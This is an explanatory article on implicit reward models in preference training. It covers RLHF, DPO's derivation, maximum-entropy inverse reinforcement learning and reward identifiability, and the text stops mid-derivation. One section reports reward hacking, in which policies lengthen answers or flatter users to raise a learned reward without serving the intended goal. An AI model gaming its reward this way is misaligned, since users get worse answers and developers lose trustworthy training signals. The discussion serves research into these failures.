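# Implicit Reward Models in Learning from Human Preferences, and Their Relation to Inverse Reinforcement Learning

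## What are explicit and implicit reward models?

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to those people are likely to prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models on human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An explicit reward model is a separate neural network trained on people's comparisons of responses. An implicit reward model computes its score from the language model being trained, so it needs no separate network. The score measures how much more likely the language model is to produce a response than it was before preference training.

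### From one comparison to a trained policy

Both kinds of reward model learn from people's choices between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The language model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The human judge preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt is usually written x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

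RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to imitate example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using about 13,000 prompts. Human labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a further set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model has to allow for noise in their choices.

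The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, does this with probabilities. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 2 gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win.

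To fit an explicit reward model, developers adjust its parameters until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. They minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

Here E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset, and log is the natural logarithm. A reward model that scores the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers equally has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the Ramaphosa answer two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores that answer two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

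In the last stage the reward model stands in for the human judge. The language model in training is now the policy, π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Developers look for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward, taken over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

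KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

again with the average over the policy's own responses. The fraction π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) is the density ratio: how many times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference does. Before training, every density ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the divergence. The divergence grows as the policy shifts its probability towards responses that were rare under the reference. The coefficient β, a positive number, sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it move far for a modest gain in reward.

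The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, included it to keep the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid. It also kept the outputs varied, and in their writing-style tasks it kept the text coherent, because they had asked labelers to judge only style. RLHF developers have typically trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] from the score before updating the policy.

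### What DPO changes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaced the score r(x, y) with

β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

This is the implicit reward. RLHF subtracts the same expression as a drift penalty, but here it is used as the score. The substitution relies on an exact relation between a reward function and the policy that maximises the penalised objective for that reward.

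Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training has made the Ramaphosa answer three times as likely as it was under the reference policy and the Zuma answer half as likely. Their implicit rewards are then about 0.11 and −0.07. The margin is 0.18, which corresponds to a 54% chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. An 88% chance requires a margin of 2, which means one density ratio must be about 485 million times the other. Fairly small changes to each token can produce a ratio this large, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments a language model builds text from. In a response of 100 tokens, raising the probability of each token by 22% is enough.

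Lowering the loss now changes the policy directly. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the change is largest for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. The policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no new responses during training. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that DPO fits a reward model and obtains the policy along with it. He calls the idea that DPO uses no reward a common misunderstanding.

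Explicit and implicit reward models differ in the final layer of the network. A language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers called the hidden representation (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, for example). The final layer normally converts such lists into probabilities for the next token. In an explicit reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give one score. An implicit reward model keeps the original layer. To score a response, one adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, subtracts the same sum under the reference policy, and multiplies the difference by β.

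An explicit reward model cannot write responses, and it can differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. With an implicit reward model, the same network scores and writes responses, and raising a response's score also raises the probability that the policy produces it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can train both kinds from the same language model, with the same data and loss. Even so, implicit reward models have tended to rank unfamiliar responses less accurately.

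### Reward hacking

A learned reward is only an estimate of what people want. Reward hacking means raising the reward that training optimises without achieving the goal its designers meant it to measure, or at the expense of that goal.

Response length is a well-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on three preference datasets and measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open-ended questions, PPO raised the average output length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared rewards before and after training among outputs of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer outputs. More of the gain remained on the other two datasets, 27% for a set of dialogues and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length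 limit before PPO.

They also replaced the learned reward with a score for length alone. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured long answers themselves. A longer answer can be better, so growth in length does not prove hacking. The reward hardly improved among answers of equal length, which is stronger evidence.

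Length still biases reward models, though not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions with short and wordy versions of the same correct answer. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised wordiness and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

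Optimisation can turn a slight bias in the reward into a noticeable behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that the policy that maximises the penalised objective shows a trait more often than the reference policy exactly when the trait correlates positively with e^(r/β) among the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Because e^(r/β) grows steeply with the reward, the responses with the very highest scores count most. They apply this to flattery, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. If labelers favour agreement, the reward model can learn to score it higher, and the policy then agrees more often. The theorem does not show how much of the flattery in real models arises this way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured flattery in several model families at successive stages of training and found that the preference stages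 added little or none.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and a short history

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal for that reward. Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also identified a key difficulty, which they called degeneracy, in which many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

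Learning from comparisons has similar origins. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which formalises the idea that people's behaviour gives evidence of their goals. Maximum-entropy IRL, a later form of IRL, uses the same exponential link between reward and choice as the Bradley–Terry model.

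Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons in 2017 because IRL needs demonstrations, and people find some behaviours hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Their labelers compared video clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to pretrained language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) developed it for summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in 2022. Labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model with DPO, and Zephyr-β and Llama 3 Instruct were among the models later trained with DPO or a variant of it.

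One set of comparisons can thus produce two rewards, one from a separate network and one from the policy's own probabilities. The gap in their accuracy on unfamiliar responses suggests that they often disagree, even though they are trained on the same data with the same loss.

The implicit reward might also help limit reward hacking, because it measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy on each response. If developers capped it at some value c, the policy could make no response more than e^(c/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. This would limit how far the policy can move, but it may not limit reward hacking.

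## How can a reward be read off a policy?

For any reward function, exactly one policy maximises RLHF's penalised objective, and a short formula gives that policy. Solving the formula for the reward yields the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula from earlier work and used it in DPO.

### From a reward to its best policy

Each prompt has its own set of response probabilities, so it is enough to solve the problem for a single prompt x. Written out with the definition of the KL divergence, the objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

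r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Since r(x, y) equals β log e^(r(x, y)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

−β log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

The denominator is the reference probability of a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not usually add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum over all possible responses is the partition function:

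Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z(x).

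Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.215 | −0.844 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.467 | 0.156 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.318 | 1.156 |

The products add up to Z ≈ 2.326, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy. Its average reward is about 1.10 and its KL divergence about 0.26, so it scores 0.84 on the objective. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.6. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, so it scores −0.30. With β at 10, the optimal policy is (0.470, 0.415, 0.115), which is close to the reference. With β at 0.1, it gives C more than 99.9% of the probability.

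### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. In the example, C has a prior probability of 0.1, the evidence favours C over A by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and C's posterior probability is 0.318. The comparison is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

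This reading also explains why the KL penalty keeps outputs varied. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes the target a distribution that spreads probability across responses. The reading also distinguishes two kinds of failure. Developers can choose a reward that defines the wrong posterior, or training can fail to reach the right one.

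Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Both descriptions lead to the same optimum, so the dispute is about which is more useful, and they concede that theirs offers little guidance on choosing training settings. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the equivalence and restates its proof for AI agents, with a whole sequence of steps in place of a single response.

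### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging it gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. The second does not contain y, so it is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example it is log 2.326, or 0.844, so the implicit rewards in the last column of the table are each 0.844 below the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The differences between them are unchanged, with C one point above B and B one point above A.

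Computing that shift for a real language model is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the computation because β log Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ].

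The derivation started from a known reward and found its best policy. In DPO the reward is unknown, and developers adjust π until its implicit reward predicts the recorded choices. They don't need a second stage to optimise a policy against that reward, because π is already the best policy for it. Putting the implicit reward into the formula for π* gives back π, because the reference probability times the density ratio is π(y|x), and these probabilities already add up to 1.

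The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each pair moves the policy. It weights the push towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one by

β · σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w ).

The σ term is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. At the start of training both implicit rewards are 0, so the term is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's reward is two points higher than the other's, and rises to 0.88 when it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate under a simpler method without this weighting.

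They also tested how close DPO comes to the optimum in a setting where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided both the reward and the preferences. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum.

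Tasks with real human preferences have no known reward to check against, so Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Lambert reports that several later studies found reinforcement learning slightly ahead. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one, and lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models trained with it.

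### How general the implicit reward is

An implicit reward is defined by a policy's probabilities, which must add up to 1, a constraint that ordinary reward functions don't have. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constraint does not limit the preferences an implicit reward can express.

Two reward functions are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, the rewards 0, 1, 2 are equivalent to 5, 6, 7 and to −0.844, 0.156, 1.156. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. The policy is the same because adding a constant to every reward multiplies each product in the formula for π*, and their sum Z(x), by the same factor, which cancels.

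The main theorem of "Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) is that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this form. The paper also proves that each class contains only one such reward. Adding a constant c to it would multiply every probability of the policy by e^(c/β), so the probabilities would add up to 1 only if c were 0. DPO therefore fixes the reward's arbitrary zero point without excluding any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can describe. The same holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings.

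The theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Language models normally meet this condition, though the probability can be very small. The theorem concerns all possible policies, so it does not guarantee that a particular network trained on a limited set of comparisons will learn the right one. It also does not cover the wider ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour over many steps.

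### What the number means

A positive implicit reward means training has made a response more likely. At the optimum, this happens when the response's reward exceeds β log Z(x). That threshold is at least as high as the average reward of the reference policy's responses (0.844 versus 0.6 in the example), so a response with an above-average reward can still have a negative implicit reward.

Preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training, and the implicit reward helps to explain why. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's responses, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), where the KL divergence has the two policies swapped. This average is 0 at the start of training and negative once the policy has moved; in the example it is −0.244. Developers often produce the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred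 responses, so those responses resemble the ones in the average, and their rewards and probabilities tend to fall with it. The margin can still widen if the rejected responses' rewards fall faster. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the preferred responses' falling probability as a defect that can make the model perform worse, and proposes a change to the training method to reduce it.

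Implicit rewards cannot rank responses to different prompts. Suppose every response to a second prompt has a reward of 5. The policy then stays the same as the reference for that prompt, so all its implicit rewards there are 0. Response B to the first prompt has a reward of only 1 but an implicit reward of 0.156, so it would wrongly appear better than all of them. Explicit reward models have a related weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they learn only the differences within each prompt from comparisons, so the data do not determine which prompt has the better responses.

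The choice of reference can change the ranking even among responses to one prompt. According to *Reward Auditor* (2025), evaluators who lack the reference model set π_ref to 1 for every response, which leaves only the policy's log-probability. In the example, A, B and C would then score −1.54, −0.76 and −1.15. B would rank above C despite its lower reward because B was four times as likely as C under the reference model.

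The two policies alone do not determine β either. If β were 0.1 in the example, the gap between the implicit rewards of C and A would shrink from 2 to 0.2. The ranking would stay the same, but the predicted chance that a person prefers C to A would drop from 88% to 55%.

The score of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it can also be split up to show how much each token contributes to the reward. In the same 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The token scores of a DPO-trained model changed at the two errors and little elsewhere, although its training data had only compared whole summaries. The evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

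### Any two models define a reward

The formula applies to any two language models that assign every response a positive probability, even if neither was trained on preferences. One can call the first the reference, choose a β, and compute an implicit reward for which the second is the optimal policy. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) extends the analysis to supervised fine-tuning and argues that a model also learns an implicit reward from example responses.

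In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) computed the implicit reward of a small fine-tuned model relative to its pretrained version. They added this reward, which captures how fine-tuning changed the small model's behaviour, to the log-probabilities of a much larger pretrained model. One of their small models was Vicuna, which its developers had fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, without preference comparisons. Across three model families, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models, as judged by GPT-4.

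The two models can come from different developers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used Google's Gemma 2 2B as the reference and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as the policy. They scored every token the two vocabularies share as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. The scores measure a difference between the two models, so they do not show that anyone trained Llama to value freedom over love.

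Christian and colleagues had to modify the implicit reward to obtain this ranking. The plain log ratio gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, because a ratio can be huge even when both probabilities are close to zero. They multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token, so that a difference counted only if it was large enough to affect the models' answers.

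## Is preference training a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, and preference training does this twice, once for people and once for the language model. Reward modelling infers a reward that would explain human labelers' choices. The implicit reward formula takes a policy's probabilities and gives the reward for which that policy is optimal. DPO makes both inferences with a single loss, so they are easy to confuse.

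### Two inferences in one loss

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the behaviour depends on the reward. Reward modelling assumes that labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Inferring the implicit reward from a policy assumes that the policy maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty.

The implicit reward that DPO learns is the reward for which the trained policy is optimal, which holds algebraically for any policy. It is also an estimate of what the labelers wanted, and its accuracy depends on the data and on how well the policy fits the data. If developers had assigned the preference labels by tossing a coin, the policy would still be optimal for its implicit reward, but that reward would contain no information about what people wanted.

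Researchers differ on whether to call preference training IRL. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, count both RLHF and DPO as IRL methods because both infer preferences or objectives from human feedback. However, their table of problem settings reserves the name for learning from recorded behaviour and puts RLHF and DPO under preference-based reinforcement learning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also treat RLHF as related to IRL but distinct, since it learns from paired preferences instead of demonstrations. Preference training is therefore IRL in the broad sense, if choosing between two responses counts as behaviour, but not in the narrow sense, because labelers judge responses instead of demonstrating the task, although the mathematics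 is nearly the same in both cases.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about when they choose a route. They collected 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of interstate and the number of left turns. They assumed that a route's reward was a weighted sum of these features and tried to find the weights.

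Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods assumed that people act optimally, which causes two problems when inferring a reward from drivers' routes. A reward of zero for everything makes every route optimal, so it fits any data. Drivers are also inconsistent, so there may be no reward that makes all their chosen routes better than the alternatives.

Ziebart and colleagues instead predicted a probability for every route. They required the predicted routes to match the drivers' routes in their average features. Many distributions meet this requirement, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. It has the form

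P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^reward over all possible routes for the trip. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero for everything no longer fits any data, because it predicts that drivers take absurd detours as often as direct routes.

The best weights are those that make the recorded routes most probable. To find them, the algorithm compares the drivers' average for each feature with the model's prediction. If drivers make two left turns per trip and the model predicts three, the weight on left turns falls. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected travel time.

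### Demonstrations and comparisons

The same model applies to text, with responses in place of routes. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the log-probability that a person writes response y to prompt x is

log P(y|x) = r(x, y) − log Σ_y′ e^(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over every possible response and equals Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model can be written in the same way:

log P(y_w preferred to y_l) = r(x, y_w) − log ( e^(r(x, y_w)) + e^(r(x, y_l)) ).

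In both formulas, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^reward. The writer chooses from all possible responses, while the labeler chooses from two. RLHF's optimal policy has the same exponential form, multiplied by the reference policy, and it matches the maximum-entropy model when the reference policy is uniform and β is 1.

Suppose the only possible responses are A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The writer produces C with a probability of 67%, and the labeler prefers C to B with a probability of 73%. If we add a response D with a reward of 5, the chance that the writer produces C drops to 5% because D is much better, but the chance that the labeler prefers C to B is still 73%.

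A demonstration is therefore evidence about every response the person could have written but did not. Using that evidence requires Z(x), because without it, one could raise the probability of the demonstrations without limit by giving every response a higher reward. The term log Z(x) prevents this by lowering the rewards of responses that are likely under the model but that people did not write. Ziebart and colleagues could compute the corresponding quantity by working backwards through the road network. There are far too many possible texts for that, so a developer who fits a separate reward network to demonstrations has to estimate the term, usually by generating responses from a policy and lowering their rewards.

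With comparisons, Z(x) appears in the probability of both responses and cancels, and the rejected response replaces the generated ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, describe maximum-entropy IRL as comparing all of an expert's behaviour with the strongest competing policy. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only one response with another. This saves much computation, but comparing B with C gives no information about D. If D never appears in the comparisons, nothing in the loss corrects its reward directly.

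### What the data leave undetermined

Even unlimited data may not single out one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to describe this ambiguity by grouping together all the rewards that would produce the same data, since no learning method can tell them apart. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the group leads to the same result. For example, someone who only wants the best policy can use any reward that has the same best policy as the true one.

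Comparisons of whole responses leave open only the constant for each prompt. A larger ambiguity appears when each token has its own reward. Call the text so far the state, s, and the text after the next token s′. Potential shaping changes the reward for that token to

r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the token and Φ is any function of the text that equals 0 once the response is complete. (In problems where later rewards count for less, a discount factor multiplies Φ(s′).) The change amounts to a bonus for reaching a state, which the policy pays back on leaving it. Over a whole response the bonuses cancel, except for Φ of the prompt, which is the same for all responses to that prompt. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

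If a two-token response has token rewards of 0 and 2, shaping can change them to 1.5 and 0.5, or to 5 and −3. Comparisons of complete responses cannot distinguish between these cases, because each pair sums to 2. In text, shaping can produce every possible division of each response's total among its tokens, because each partial text can be reached by only one sequence of tokens.

Demonstrations have a similar limit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied people or machines that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, as the maximum-entropy approach assumes. They proved that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for a whole family of rewards:

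f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ].

Here λ sets the size of the entropy bonus, γ is the discount factor, and v is the value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each state. Every choice of v gives a different reward with the same optimal policy, because the policy has fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 15 rewards, but the policy has only 10 independent numbers because its probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 5 free values, one for each state.

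It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an action is chosen for its immediate reward or for future ones. A driver who always takes the river road may enjoy the road itself, or may like where it leads. Changing where the road leads and seeing whether the driver still takes it would help settle the question. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. These conditions are hard to arrange for ordinary text generation, where adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

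*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this limit also holds for continuous states and actions. In a fixed environment, demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the optimal policy never reaches. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, and derives how accurately a limited number of demonstrations can recover it.

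### The language model as a soft Q-function

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action, but a language model produces it token by token. Rafailov and colleagues therefore derived DPO again in their 2024 paper, this time with a reward for each token. They used the Q-function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Q(s, a) is the total future reward from choosing token a after text s and then continuing optimally. In this setting it also includes the KL penalty. The policy and the value function follow from it:

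π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) = β log Σ_a e^(Q(s, a)/β).

V is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value, which is why researchers call Q a soft Q-function.

Language models already have this form. The final layer gives each possible next token a number, its logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales them to add up to 1. The logits can therefore serve as Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but implies different token rewards. This is the freedom to choose v that Cao and colleagues described.

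To find a reward for each token, one reverses the Bellman equation, which states that the Q-value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the text that follows. With the KL penalty included, the reversed equation is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V(s′).

IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) introduced this kind of step. It imitates demonstrations by learning a Q-function instead of a separate reward. Inverse Preference Learning (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) applied the idea to human comparisons. It calculates the rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss from a Q-function, so it needs no reward network. Unlike DPO, it still requires a reinforcement learning loop and a discount factor.

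When one adds up the token rewards of a response, most of the values cancel. What remains is the implicit reward of the whole response plus V of the prompt. That last term equals β log Z(x), and it cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the DPO loss comes out exactly as before. For a single token, the same algebra gives

β log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

A token's implicit reward is its true reward after potential-based shaping, with the value function V as the potential. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. It measures how much the token improves or worsens the prospects of the response.

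Suppose the question is again who the South African president is, β is 1, and the reference policy is equally likely to answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" or "Jacob Zuma". Suppose also that each first name and surname is one token, and that the first name determines the surname. The correct answer earns a reward of 2 when it is complete, and the wrong one earns 0.

| Token | Reward | Value before the token | Value after the token | Implicit reward |
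|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyril | 0 | 1.43 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Ramaphosa | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Jacob | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| Zuma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true reward is given at "Ramaphosa", but the implicit reward falls entirely on the first names, because they determine the answer. The two responses still differ by 2 points in total. Token scores can locate a mistake, as they did in the summary of the job offer, because they mark where the expected reward changed. They do not show which words the labelers valued, because comparisons of whole responses cannot determine this.

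If a DPO model's probabilities encode future reward, then searching for a more likely response should find a better one. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely. Keeping five improved the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which the researchers took as a sign of over-optimisation.

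### Do people judge reward or regret?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare the total reward of two options. Knox and colleagues proposed that people may instead judge regret, meaning how far a series of decisions falls short of the best available ones. Suppose labelers compare two short clips of a robot that earns a reward for reaching a door. In the first, it starts beside the door, wanders about and eventually goes through. In the second, it starts far away and walks straight towards the door, but the clip ends before it arrives. The robot earns more reward in the first clip but makes better decisions in the second. If labelers prefer the second clip, a model fitted to their choices has learned an advantage function rather than a reward function.

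The objection matters little for ordinary DPO data. The total advantage of a complete response is its total reward minus V of the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so regret and total reward predict the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues proved for DPO that the advantage yields the same preference probabilities as the original reward.

The two theories predict different preferences when people compare fragments with different starting points, or when luck affects the outcome. For example, an AI agent may choose a sensible web search that fails because a server is down. The attempt was poor in terms of total reward but as good as any other in terms of regret. Contrastive Preference Learning, a method that Hejna and colleagues published in 2024, uses the regret model to extend direct training on preferences to general decision problems like these.

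Mistaking an advantage for a reward does not change the optimal policy in the original environment, because the two differ only by shaping. In a new environment, the same mistake can lead to a worse policy, because an advantage includes a prediction of what will happen next that may no longer hold.

### Is supervised fine-tuning also IRL?

If a policy's probabilities always define a reward, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should produce one too, without any comparisons. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that SFT has the same objective as a special case of IQ-Learn. With β set to 1, the IQ-Learn objective for an example response is

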